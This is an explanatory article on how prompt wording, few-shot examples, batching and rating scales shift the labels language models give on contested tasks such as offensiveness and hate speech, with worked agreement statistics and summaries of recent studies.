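# How few-shot examples, prompt wording and rating scales change the labels language models give when there is no ground truth

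## What is labelling by a language model, and when does a task have no ground truth?

Labelling means assigning a category or a score to a text, such as marking a comment as toxic or giving an answer four points out of five. Social scientists often call this coding, and computer scientists call it annotation. People did it by hand for decades, but researchers and AI developers now do much of it with large language models, programs that continue a text by predicting what comes next. The researcher describes the task in ordinary language, adds the text and takes the model's reply as the label. Many of these labels concern qualities people disagree about, such as offensiveness, emotion or political leaning. Rewording the description can change such a label, and there are no agreed correct answers to check the wordings against.

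Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues (2021), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, had five American crowd workers judge whether each of 10,753 tweets was offensive. One of the tweets was "This is why so many people think Germans are the worst tourist." Three workers called it offensive and two did not, as reported by Leonardelli, Uma and colleagues (2023) in *SemEval-2023 Task 11*. Both answers are understandable, because the tweet can be read as an insult to a whole nation or as a mild complaint about tourists.

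To get a model's label for the tweet, a researcher writes a prompt, which is all the text that goes into the model. The illustrative prompt below condenses the instructions and definition that the crowd workers received. Its two examples are tweets, with their hashtags removed, on which all five workers agreed.

| Part of the prompt | Text |
| --- | --- |
| Instructions | Decide whether the tweet is offensive. Judge only how abusive it is, whatever your opinion of the topic. |
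| Definition | Offensive: rude, profane or violent language that attacks a person or group, including sarcasm that aims to hurt. |
| Examples | "Stand for something or else fall for anything." Label: 0. "Crazy idiots. This is batshit bullshit." Label: 1. |
| Output scale | Answer with one digit: 1 for offensive, 0 for not offensive. |
| Item | "This is why so many people think Germans are the worst tourist." |

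A few-shot prompt includes a handful of labelled examples, while a zero-shot prompt includes none. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (Reiter, Kern and colleagues, 2026) prints a real prompt that states the task, defines hate speech, lists the permitted codes, shows one example tweet with its labels and then presents the item to be labelled.

Another careful researcher could have filled in any of these rows differently, including the definition. Three of the five workers found "I love this shit! #BlackLivesMatter" offensive. The guidelines of OffensEval, a competition in detecting offensive tweets, explicitly counted profanity as offensive, so this tweet would clearly qualify. Under the definition in the table, the natural label is 0 because the tweet attacks nobody.

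### How a prompt becomes a label

Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, write out the mechanism in full. Software joins all parts of the prompt into one sequence and cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From this sequence the model computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, as a candidate for the next position. A formula then turns the scores into probabilities:

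p(t) = exp(z_t / T) / Σ exp(z_s / T), with the sum running over all tokens s

T is the temperature, a setting that the user can often choose. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring token, and a high one spreads it out. The software then either draws a token at random according to the probabilities or always takes the most likely one. Users call the second option temperature 0.

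As an invented example, suppose the software allows only the answers 0 ("not offensive") and 1 ("offensive"), and that for the tweet about tourists the score of "1" is 0.2 higher than the score of "0". The model then answers "offensive" with probability 55% at temperature 1, 66% at temperature 0.3 and 100% at temperature 0. If the researcher replaces a word in the instructions and the gap between the scores moves from +0.2 to −0.1, the model answers "not offensive" every time at temperature 0. For a crude insult the gap might be 6, and the same shift of 0.3 would lower the probability of "offensive" at temperature 1 only from 99.8% to 99.7%.

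The decision boundary is the point at which two labels are equally probable. Small changes to the text shift the label probabilities of every item a little, and items near the boundary switch labels. Temperature 0 makes this harder to notice, because a label with a 55% probability is as steady across repeated runs as one with a 99% probability.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an analysis from the AI company Thinking Machines, starts from the observation that commercial services vary their output even at temperature 0. Camuffo and colleagues describe rounding as one cause. The hardware calculates with few digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can slightly change the result, and this can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely. When a model writes out reasoning before it answers, a small early difference can grow into a different argument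 and a different label, because the model computes each token from the text so far.

### Where the labels go

Social scientists use the labels as data. A survey researcher may have thousands of answers to an open question and want to know how many mention immigration. *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026), the report of a task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research, reviews such uses. In one comparison it describes, six models sorted English survey answers about the most important issue into 50 categories, and the best came within one percentage point of human coders' accuracy. In another, on German answers about why people took part in a survey, only a model with additional training on the task did well enough. Management researchers have used models to score business plans and investor pitches, including on how "scientific"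 a founder's decisions are.

Labels also serve as training data. A social media company that wants to train an automatic filter needs posts labelled according to its own content policy (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021, *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*). If a language model labels the posts, the filter learns the model's interpretation of the policy.

In AI development, the item to be labelled is often another model's answer to a question, and the label is a grade for the answer's quality. A model that gives these grades is called a judge. Strong judges often agree with human evaluators, but Rothschild and colleagues also cite evidence that models prefer text written by models, and they warn against evaluation by "LLMs all the way down".

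### When a correct label exists

How worrying an unstable label is depends on whether a correct one exists. Some tasks have ground truth, a correct label that exists independently of whoever does the labelling, even if finding it takes work. In a test that Rothschild and colleagues describe, a model extracted people's answers to multiple-choice questions from transcripts of telephone surveys. Each respondent chose one of the options, and a careful reader of the transcript can find out which, so it is clear what it means for the finished data set to be 97% accurate.

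For other tasks, the correct answer is set by convention. Facebook's moderators worked from some 300 pages of guidelines, which a whistleblower shared in 2021. A moderator who departs from such a codebook has made a mistake, even if many people outside the company would agree with the moderator. Röttger and colleagues call this approach prescriptive, in contrast to a descriptive one that asks labellers for their own view. In their experiment, three groups of 20 people labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. Agreement averaged 74% in the group that gave personal opinions, 94% in the group with detailed guidelines, and 73% in the group given only a short definition of hate speech and asked whether each tweet met the criteria. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.20, 0.78 and 0.15, where 1 is perfect.

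So a short definition did not work as a codebook, apparently because people with little guidance fell back on their own views. Most instructions that fit into a prompt like the one above are closer to the short definition than to the detailed guidelines. The experiment had only human labellers, so it cannot show how a model handles cases the definition leaves open.

On other tasks, people disagree for good reasons. For example, three Muslim immigrants in the United Kingdom and three other people labelled 1,120 tweets about Brexit and immigration for hate speech. Leonardelli, Uma and colleagues report that whenever each group was unanimous and the two groups disagreed, the immigrants were the ones who saw hate. Careless labelling would have produced splits in both directions.

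The tweets with three-to-two votes in the American collection support the same conclusion, though less strongly. Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues had removed workers who failed too many control questions, so inattention probably does not explain the split votes. In the contested tweets, they found missing context, anger with no particular target and many rhetorical questions. They also trained classifiers on contested tweets, once with the real majority labels and once with random ones. F1, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.64 with the real labels to 0.51 with the random ones. The votes therefore carried information, but this does not show that the two outvoted workers had good reasons in any given case.

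Camuffo and colleagues advise against using model labels at all when experts substantively disagree about a construct, the quality that a label is meant to capture. Followed strictly, this advice would rule out much current work on toxicity and political stance.

Whether a task has a ground truth depends on more than its subject matter. A platform enforcing its hate speech policy can check labels against its codebook, but a sociologist studying how people perceive hate speech has no single right answer. Tasks that look factual can also lack a single answer. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) mentions image labellers who disagreed over whether a picture of a bird counts as a "bird". It also cites an experiment in which people were more willing to say that an outfit had certain features than to say that those features broke a dress code.

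### What a majority vote discards

Researchers usually handle disagreement by collecting several labels per item and keeping the most common one, or the average for numerical ratings. With votes of 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1, the tweet about German tourists becomes "offensive", the same label as "Crazy idiots", which all five workers called offensive. Votes can tie when the number of labellers is even. In the version of the Brexit collection that Leonardelli, Uma and colleagues released, a random draw settled ties. The official label was therefore random for the tweets where the groups differed most, with all three immigrants giving one label and all three others giving the opposite.

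Annotators often disagree in data of this kind. The table shows three datasets that *Bridging the Gap* (Muscato, Li and colleagues, 2025), a later few-shot study, also used.

| Collection | Construct | Items | Labellers per item | All labellers agreed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HS-Brexit | Hate speech in tweets | 1,120 | 6 | 69% |
| MD-Agreement | Offensiveness in tweets | 10,753 | 5 | 42% |
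| ConvAbuse | Abuse in conversations with chatbots | 4,050 | up to 8 | 86% |

These rates do not rank the constructs by difficulty. The tweets in MD-Agreement, the collection with the German tourists, were deliberately chosen because they were expected to divide people. An estimated 69% of the unfiltered pool would have drawn unanimous votes. Much of the agreement is also about harmless texts. In MD-Agreement, the vote was unanimous for half of the tweets that the majority found inoffensive, compared with about a quarter of those that the majority found offensive.

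The perspectivist movement objects to reducing labellers' votes to a single label. Fleisig and colleagues argue that if reasonable people who fully understand the task still disagree, the true label is undefined and a vote cannot uncover it. A vote also favours the largest group of labellers. Someone whose label is far from the average counts as biased in the statistical sense, but may belong to the community under discussion and know more about it than the other labellers. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) add in *Dealing with Disagreements* that labels can be inconsistent because different people usually label different items. The same phrase can be labelled hateful in one sentence and harmless in the next, depending on who labelled each one.

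They instead trained a model to predict each labeller's judgements separately and combined the predictions only at the end. On seven yes-or-no tasks about hate speech and emotion, this model did as well as one trained on majority labels, or better, even on the conventional measure of how well it predicted the majority label.

Fleisig and colleagues acknowledge several problems with perspectivism. Without a correct label, it is hard to tell a minority opinion from random clicking. Most perspectivist papers still evaluate their systems against majority labels. Some users of labels also need a single answer, such as a moderator who must either remove a post or leave it up. The approach has not become standard practice, though work on it continues. The Learning with Disagreements competitions, which supply the individual votes along with the texts, drew more than 130 registered teams in 2023.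 The third edition, described in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), had fewer participants.

### Four criteria for a model's labels

Without ground truth, we cannot tell from a single accuracy figure whether a model's labels are good. Rothschild and colleagues divide this question into four criteria.

Validity concerns whether the outputs match the intended concept. A model that labels every tweet with a swear word as offensive may often agree with people even though it only detects swearing. The task force treats validity as a precondition for the rest, since without it a good score may reflect success at a related task.

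Performance is how well the model does the task by a concrete measure, such as agreement with human labels on the same items. Researchers should choose the measure and the acceptable threshold before they use the model. For a contested construct, the human labels are only reference labels, which may or may not deserve to be called correct. For example, a model that labels the tweet about tourists inoffensive disagrees with the majority but agrees with two people out of five.

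Reliability means that the same process, repeated under the same conditions, gives consistent results. The task force's example is a researcher who classifies new survey answers every week with an unchanged prompt. If the provider changes the model without the researcher knowing, the share of answers in each category can shift, and the researcher may mistake this for a change in public opinion.

Sensitivity is how much results change under reasonable variations in the prompt, the input data or the choice of model. The task force compares sensitivity testing to the robustness checks in which statisticians re-estimate a result under other assumptions.

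Researchers use "reliability" and "sensitivity" loosely. Camuffo and colleagues, for example, use "cross-prompt reliability" for what the task force would call sensitivity. The distinction matters because a model can give consistent labels under one prompt and different labels under another that is just as defensible. Reiter and colleagues measure the two separately, comparing repeated runs of a fixed set-up and comparing different set-ups. Both comparisons need only the model's own labels, so they work without reference labels. The task force notes that when small changes alter the results a great deal, the validity of the whole labelling task may be in doubt.

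## How can sensitivity be measured when no label is known to be right?

Measuring sensitivity requires only the model's labels under two prompts. Suppose a model marks 100 posts as toxic or not toxic, once under prompt A and once under prompt B. It marks the same 10 posts as toxic and the same 70 as not toxic both times. The other 20 posts get a different label when the prompt changes.

The flip rate is the share of items whose label changes:

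flip rate = (1/N) Σ 1[a_i ≠ b_i]

Here N is the number of items, a_i and b_i are the labels of item i under prompts A and B, and the bracket is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The flip rate is 20% whichever way the labels move, but the direction affects the estimate of how common toxic posts are. If all 20 flipped posts change from not toxic under A to toxic under B, prevalence rises from 10% to 30%, so the prevalence difference, p_B − p_A, is 20 percentage points. If 10 posts flip each way, prevalence is 20% under both prompts and the difference is zero.

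Two prompts can disagree about individual posts even when the difference is zero. In the balanced case, a platform that removes toxic posts would take down 20 under either prompt, but the two sets would have only 10 posts in common.

Counting label flips by direction helps. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) does this for models that judge whether a text is biased. It compares their decisions on clean and noisy versions of the same text, counts flips from neutral to biased separately from flips from biased to neutral, and uses a binomial test to check whether the split could be due to chance. If both directions were equally likely, the probability of 20 flips one way and none the other, as in the example, would be about two in a million.

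### Agreement beyond chance

The two prompts agree on 80% of the posts, but two labellers who ignored the posts and marked them at random would also agree on many. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

The observed agreement p_o is the share of items that get the same label from both prompts. The expected agreement p_e is what two independent labellers would reach if they used each label as often as the two prompts did. In the one-way case, p_e is 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.66, so kappa is 0.14 / 0.34 = 0.41. In the balanced case, p_e is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68, so kappa is 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.38. Kappa is slightly higher in the one-way case, even though the estimate triples there from 0.1 to 0.3.

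With more than two prompts or runs, researchers often use Fleiss' kappa. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, gives the formula for a single item with m labels, of which n_j fall into category j:

P_i = Σ n_j (n_j − 1) / (m (m − 1))

If four of five prompts call a post toxic, P_i is 6 / 10 = 0.6, because six of the ten pairs of prompts agree. Fleiss' kappa replaces p_o with the average of P_i over all items. For p_e, it pools the labels from all prompts and adds up the squared share of each category.

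Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha can handle missing labels, and the researcher can choose how much each kind of disagreement counts. With squared differences on a scale from 1 to 5, a change from 1 to 2 counts as 1 and a change from 1 to 5 counts as 16. For two labellers with complete categorical data, alpha is not quite equivalent to Cohen's kappa, although James describes it that way. Alpha pools the labels as Fleiss' kappa does, so it differs from Cohen's kappa whenever the prompts use the labels at different rates.

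| Measure | All 20 flips towards toxic | 10 flips each way |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flip rate | 20% | 20% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Prevalence difference | 20 points | 0 points |

All of these agreement coefficients depend on how common the label is. Suppose two prompts disagree on 4 of 100 posts, two in each direction. If each prompt marks half of the posts toxic, Cohen's kappa is 0.92. If each marks 3 posts toxic, kappa is 0.31. So a rare construct can look much less stable than a common one at the same flip rate. Gwet's AC1, a coefficient that estimates chance agreement differently, is 0.92 and 0.96 respectively.

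The prompt stability score and the inter-prompt reliability of *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) also measure agreement, but across whole sets of prompts.

### Scores on a numerical scale

For scores, the size of a change matters as well as its frequency. If the two prompts use different scales, the researcher first rescales each score to run from 0 to 1:

z = (score − lowest possible score) / (highest possible score − lowest possible score)

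A 2 on a scale from 1 to 5 becomes 0.25, and a 3 on a scale from 0 to 10 becomes 0.30. The mean absolute difference is then the average distance between the two rescaled scores of each item:

mean absolute difference = (1/N) Σ |z_i,A − z_i,B|

Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, use it as one of their two measures of scale sensitivity. A value of 0.10 means scores move by a tenth of the scale on average.

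The flip rate alone is too crude for scores because it ignores how far they move. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o grade answers from 1 to 5, then added to the prompt a sample answer worth 5 points. About 46% of the scores changed on each of two collections of answers, but the average change, counting unchanged scores as zero, was 0.56 points on one collection and 0.72 on the other. Divided by the scale's 4-point range, these averages are 0.14 and 0.18.

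Many studies report a Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. Suppose four answers receive the scores 1, 2, 3 and 4 under prompt A and 2, 3, 4 and 5 under prompt B. The correlation is a perfect 1, although every score changed. The shift is harmless if the researcher only wants to rank the answers, but it is a serious problem if answers need at least 4 points to pass, because one passes under A and two pass under B.

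The intraclass correlation for absolute agreement does register such a shift. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, give the formula for raters, and it works the same way with prompts in their place:

ICC(A,1) = (MS_I − MS_E) / (MS_I + (k − 1) MS_E + (k/n)(MS_R − MS_E))

For n items and k prompts, an analysis of variance gives three mean squares. MS_I reflects how much the items' average scores differ, MS_R how much the prompts' average scores differ, and MS_E the remaining variation. In the example, MS_I is 3.33, MS_R is 2 and MS_E is 0, so the coefficient is 3.33 / (3.33 + 1) = 0.77. A second version, the consistency coefficient, leaves out the MS_R term and gives 1. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend computing both, since a consistency coefficient above the one for absolute agreement indicates a systematic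 shift.

The intraclass correlation also depends on which items the researcher picked, because it compares the shift with the differences among the items. If the four answers had been closer in quality, with scores of 2, 2, 3 and 3 rising to 3, 3, 4 and 4, the same one-point shift would have given a correlation of 0.40.

### The design effect

Someone who publishes an estimate such as "20% of posts are toxic" usually adds a margin of error. The usual margin covers only sampling, the chance that another random set of posts would have given a different figure. The design effect is the factor by which the variance grows once other sources of variation are included:

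design effect = total variance of the estimate / sampling variance

For a share p of n items, the sampling variance is p(1 − p)/n. In the example with 100 posts and an average prevalence of 20%, it is 0.0016. In the one-way case, the two estimates, 10% and 30%, have a variance of 0.02, so the design effect is (0.0016 + 0.02) / 0.0016 = 13.5. In the balanced case, the design effect is 1. Two prompts are far too few to estimate the variance reliably, so 13.5 is only an illustration.

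Reiter and colleagues had seven models label 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech, three times under each of 12 set-ups. The set-ups used the same definitions but varied whether the model received one tweet or six at a time, labelled both constructs together, and had to state its confidence. This gave 252 prevalence estimates for each construct, and a statistical model split the differences among them into parts due to the run, the set-up and the choice of model. For hate speech, sampling alone gave a margin of ±1.7 percentage points. Adding the variation between runs raised it to ±1.8, adding the set-ups raised it to ±11.4, and adding the choice of model raised it to ±17.7. The final design effect was 110.6. By this estimate, the 3,000 labelled tweets measure prevalence about as precisely as 27 tweets would if sampling were the only source of error.

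Design effects are hard to compare across studies because sampling variance shrinks as the number of texts grows, while the variance from prompts and models does not. With 300 tweets instead of 3,000, the same models and set-ups would have given a design effect of about 12. The margin of error in percentage points is easier to interpret.

### How many labels would have flipped anyway?

Some labels change when the same prompt is run again. If 5% of labels flip between two identical runs, a flip rate of 6% between two prompts is weak evidence that changing the prompt had an effect. A researcher therefore needs a rerun baseline, the flip rate between repeated runs of the same prompt.

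Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, had LLM judges read records of what AI agents had done and label each record safe or unsafe under a written policy. The judges first labelled each record three times with the same prompt at temperature 0, and the share of pairs of runs that disagreed was the baseline. They then labelled the records under rewritten policies with the same content. The paper subtracts the baseline from the flip rate between prompts and calls the result the excess flip rate. The table adds the baseline back to the published excess flip rate to show what a study without reruns would have found.

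| Judge | Flip rate between wordings | Flip rate between reruns | Excess flip rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.7% | 1.1% | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8.5% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 7.9% | 6.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 5.5% | 6.3% | −0.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.3% | 0.7% | 3.6% |

Without the baseline correction, GPT-5.4-mini looks almost twice as sensitive to wording as Claude Haiku 4.5. But most of its flips would have happened without a change in wording, and its flip rate above the baseline is less than a third of Haiku's. Weng and colleagues write that GPT-5.4-mini would appear the most unstable judge without the correction, but Gemini and DeepSeek have slightly higher uncorrected rates in their results.

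The way researchers count unusable answers can affect measured sensitivity more than the baseline does. Gemini often returned text that the software could not read as a label. When the researchers counted each such answer to a rewritten policy as a flip, Gemini's excess flip rate rose from 7.6% to 26.6%.

Subtracting the baseline of just one prompt can also hide an effect. Suppose a model calls a certain post toxic with probability 50% under prompt A and 90% under prompt B. Two runs of A disagree half of the time, and so do a run of A and a run of B, so the excess is zero despite the large change. Reruns of B disagree only 18% of the time. If p and q are the two probabilities, the flip rate between prompts minus the average of both rerun rates is

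p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) − [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] = (p − q)²

In the example this is 0.16, the square of 0.4. It is zero only when the two probabilities are equal, so rerunning both prompts is worthwhile.

The baseline, which is how much labels vary when the same prompt is rerun, has to come from the same model and settings as the comparison between prompts. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) ran four judges ten times each at temperature 0 on three collections of questions. The rerun flip rate was 0.13% for a Claude Haiku model and between 5% and 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Temperature matters at least as much as the model. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert et al., 2026) repeated fixed prompts five times on 100 items per model and found a Fleiss' kappa of 0.89 at a temperature close to 0 and 0.39 at a temperature of 0.7. At the higher temperature, a kappa of 0.39 between two prompts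 would therefore show no more disagreement than repeating a single prompt.

A single pair of reruns is an unreliable baseline. *Exact on Paper* (2026) describes an automatic test for whether a technical change to a model's servers alters graded answers. As a check, the test was applied to three runs of an unchanged system, with each treated in turn as the changed one, and one of the three failed. The pairs of runs differed on 25 to 62 items, and the run that failed was compared with a baseline from the pair that happened to differ least. The paper recommends at least three reruns, some with the requests in a different order, as in normal operation. Three may well be enough. When Weng and colleagues doubled their reruns from three to six, no baseline moved by more than 0.4 percentage points.

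Agreement between reruns of the same prompt is also a better baseline for judging kappa than the usual thresholds. Subasic and colleagues treat a kappa above 0.61 as generally acceptable, and the textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses 0.6, but James notes that there is no universal agreement on such cut-offs. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a judge labelled research questions from astronomy. Reruns at temperature 0 agreed with a kappa of 0.90 to 0.95, while a reworded prompt with the same meaning agreed with the original at 0.68 and 0.72 on the two kinds of label. The kappas for the reworded prompt pass the usual thresholds but are well below those for the reruns.

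Many published flip rates have no baseline from rerunning the same prompt. Li, Dou and colleagues set the temperature to 0 and report no reruns. The sample answer that changed 46% of GPT-4o's scores very probably had a real effect. The 16% that changed on one collection when Roman numerals replaced the digits 1 to 5 are harder to judge, because some of them could have changed on a rerun anyway.

### What stable labels do not show

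All the measures above compare labels with other labels from a model, so they cannot show whether the labels capture the construct. For example, a judge that answers "safe" every time has a flip rate of zero. Perfect stability is even a bad sign if the prompts differ in a way that should change the label.

Weng and colleagues test for this by also giving each judge a strict and a lenient version of the policy. The lenient one might prohibit only "clear and significant violations" instead of any violation. Between 32% and 71% of the labels changed, depending on the judge, and all but one of the more than 500 changes went from unsafe to safe. So the judges did respond to the policy's content. The test needs no reference labels, only a prediction of which way the labels should move. It doesn't show whether the judges drew the line in the right place under either policy.

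A prompt that counts profanity as offensive should produce different labels from one that does not. Before treating a changed label as a fault in the model, the researcher has to show that both prompts defined the task in the same way.

### When do two prompts ask the same thing?

Subasic and colleagues treat asking a judge whether a chatbot's reply is "understandable" as equivalent to asking whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend". But a reply can be understandable without being easy to understand, so a careful person might answer yes to the first question and no to the second. The paper's appendix makes much the same point. The two questions may have the same content in formal semantics, but a reader who assumes that every word has a purpose will take the longer phrase as a hint to be stricter. Similarly, a prompt that explains what scores of 1 and 5 mean is more informative than one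 that only asks for a score from 1 to 5.

A language model usually writes the alternative prompts. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) instructed a model to rephrase the labelling prompts, keep exactly the same task and add no new information. This leaves the model that writes the new prompts to judge whether they are equivalent to the originals. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) adds a second step because rephrasing sometimes shifts the meaning slightly. A model checks each candidate and keeps it only if the intent, constraints and meaning are the same, with no requirement added or removed.

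Another option is to measure similarity with software that turns each text into a list of numbers and compares the lists. The prompts of Subasic and colleagues had an average similarity of 0.93, where 1 means identical. Similarity did not predict whether two prompts would produce the same labels, with a correlation of −0.11. They take this as evidence that models react to superficial features of the wording. But nearly all their prompts scored between 0.92 and 0.95, a range so narrow that a correlation would be hard to detect, and a score for overall similarity may barely change when a prompt's strictness changes slightly.

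People can judge whether two prompts ask for the same thing, but they disagree too. Subasic and colleagues asked three people whether pairs of prompts required the same task, and the average rating was 76 out of 100. This suggests that the prompts were close in meaning but not necessarily interchangeable. In *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026), three researchers compared 328 reworded instructions for AI agents with the originals and disagreed on 39 of them. On review, the team accepted 30 of the 39, found 8 ambiguous about which object they meant and rejected one that had changed a fork into a tine. Definitions of toxicity leave more room for disagreement than these instructions about physical objects.

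Weng and colleagues use the most demanding procedure. Three people compared each rewritten policy with the original on six points: how strong the obligations are, what they cover, which exceptions apply, who bears the burden of proof, what happens by default and how much risk the policy tolerates. A rewrite counted as equivalent only if all three found all six points unchanged, and 97% passed at the first attempt. Among the rewrites that passed, those that moved the exceptions to the front of the policy still flipped up to 9.1% of labels beyond the baseline. The researchers acknowledge that this move may change which obligation stands out, and they treat their count of unreasonable flips as an upper bound.

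Strict equivalence may be the wrong standard for much research, though. Reiter and colleagues ask only whether a set-up is defensible, meaning that a competent researcher could reasonably have chosen it. Labelling six tweets at a time is not the same task as labelling one, but both are defensible. If they lead to different prevalence estimates, the published figure depends on an arbitrary choice, whether or not the model made a mistake. But two defensible definitions of hate speech may describe different constructs. If one covers insults against politicians and the other does not, the estimates differ partly because they measure different things, and the researcher has to decide which one to study.

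## How much do labels change when the instructions are reworded or rearranged?

### Twelve layouts for the same tweets

Reiter and colleagues compared 12 task designs that all use the same definitions. The model judged offensive language and hate speech in separate requests, in one request with offensive language first, or in one request with hate speech first. They ran each version with single tweets or batches of six, and with or without a request for a confidence score. Batching cuts the cost by about three quarters, so a researcher with many texts and a small budget would probably choose it.

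The researchers ran every design three times at temperature 1 on seven models from OpenAI, Mistral and Meta, which gave about 756,000 labels per construct. The median Fleiss' kappa between the three runs of a design was 0.91. To compare designs, the researchers used each tweet's most common label from the three runs. The median Cohen's kappa between two designs of the same model was 0.76. The most common of three labels is steadier than a single label, so the drop from 0.91 to 0.76 probably understates the effect of the design. The median kappa between the models' labels and the majority human label was 0.54.

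The table gives each model's average kappas. The last two columns show the change in hate speech prevalence, in percentage points, when the model received six tweets at a time instead of one, and when it judged both constructs together, offensive language first, instead of separately.

| Model | Kappa, reruns | Kappa, designs | Kappa, human majority | Six tweets at a time | Both constructs together |
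| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.54 | −3.3 | −5.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.59 | +3.6 | +1.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.47 | +8.8 | +11.7 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.56 | −2.2 | −2.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.34 | +11.0 | −1.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.54 | −4.2 | +4.9 |
| Llama 4 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.50 | −0.8 | +7.5 |

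A model's consistency across reruns is a poor guide to how much its labels change with the prompt design. Llama 4 was the most consistent across reruns, but its labels changed between designs as much as those of Mistral Medium 3.5, which was less consistent. GPT-5.4 was the least sensitive to design, but its most common label still changed across designs for 14% of the tweets on offensive language and 15% on hate speech. The share was 20% to 38% for the other models, except the small Llama 3.1 8B, where it was above 70%.

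The share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%, depending on the model and design. Much of this variation is between models. Averaged over the designs, GPT-5.4 labelled 18.6% of the tweets as hate speech and GPT-4o-mini 39.8%.

The same design change often moved different models' estimates in opposite directions. Batching raised the estimated prevalence of hate speech for three models and lowered it for four, so a correction based on one model could make another's estimate worse. Averages across models can also mislead, because a single model can strongly affect them. Asking for a confidence score lowered the estimated prevalence of hate speech by 1.0 point on average, but this came entirely from a 12.3-point drop for Llama 3.1 8B. Estimates from the other six models rose by 0.9 points on average. Batching lowered the estimated prevalence of offensive language by 5.9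 points on average, or by 3.5 points without Llama 3.1 8B, whose estimate fell by 20 points.

Some of the batching effect may come from the examples in the prompts. Of the two prompts that Reiter and colleagues print, the one for single tweets has one example, a tweet labelled offensive but not hateful. The one for batches adds a second example, a tweet with a racist slur labelled as both. The models that received batches had therefore also seen an example of hate speech, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of batching from that of the extra example.

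For offensive language, the margin of error is ±1.5 percentage points from sampling alone, ±11.1 when variation across reruns and designs is included, and ±12.8 when variation across models is added. The design effect is 57.7 without the choice of model and 76.7 with it. For hate speech, the design effects are 45.5 and 110.6. The figures without the choice of model are more relevant to a researcher who has already chosen a model but not a design.

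These results concern only layout, because the wording of the definitions and instructions stayed the same. The experiment also did not ask models to reason before answering, and it included no models from Anthropic or Google.

### The same question in other words

Camuffo and colleagues tested wording directly, but on a very small scale. In August 2025, they gave a model descriptions of two clothing businesses. Business A sold eco-friendly children's wear by subscription, and business B sold sustainable clothes to millennials. They asked the model to take an investor's viewpoint and choose the business more likely to succeed. They phrased the question in five ways, sent each version 20 times and compared the probabilities the model assigned to the two answers.

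Replacing "more likely to succeed" with the clumsier "more probable to succeed" moved the probability by 3.2 percentage points, which could be chance. Asking instead which business model "has the greater likelihood of success" moved it by 16.5 points. When the phrase about the investor's viewpoint came at the end of the question instead of the beginning, the answers differed from those to the other four versions by 8.4 to 28.1 points.

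The same researchers also changed the construct on purpose, by asking which business model was "better written". That moved the probability by 12.7 points, less than rewording "more likely to succeed" as "greater likelihood of success" did. The test used one pair of texts, which is too few to conclude that the model is more sensitive to grammar than to meaning. If A describes the better business and is also better written, the two questions should have similar answers.

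One pair is also not enough to estimate a flip rate. Twenty requests per wording show fairly precisely how the probability moved for these two businesses, but not how many of 1,000 other pairs would get a different label. In a related test with GPT-4o, the probability of A under one unchanged prompt ranged from 68% to 92% over 100 requests. A 16.5-point drop from 80% would leave A the more likely answer, so the label at temperature 0 would stay the same.

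The order of the questions can also change the scores. Camuffo and colleagues had four OpenAI models score a description of a new company from 0 to 100 on ten criteria, such as its team and its finances. When they listed the criteria in a different order, the scores of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini moved by about 7 points on average over the ten criteria, and those of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini by about 2 points. Asking about each criterion in a separate request instead of all together moved the scores by an average of 3 to 6 points, and the GPT-5 models were no steadier than the older ones. Part of each shift is ordinary variation between runs, since each version was run only 30 times.

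*What's in a Prompt?* (Atreja, Ashkinaze and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment, with more texts but older models. It tested every combination of four prompt choices: whether the prompt included definitions, whether it asked for a label or a numerical score, whether it asked for an explanation, and whether it was the standard or a concise version. GPT-3.5, PaLM 2, Falcon-7B and GPT-4o labelled toxicity, sentiment, the stance of tweets towards rumours, and the framing of news headlines. The first three models date from 2023 or before and GPT-4o from 2024, so the sizes of the effects are mainly of historical interest.

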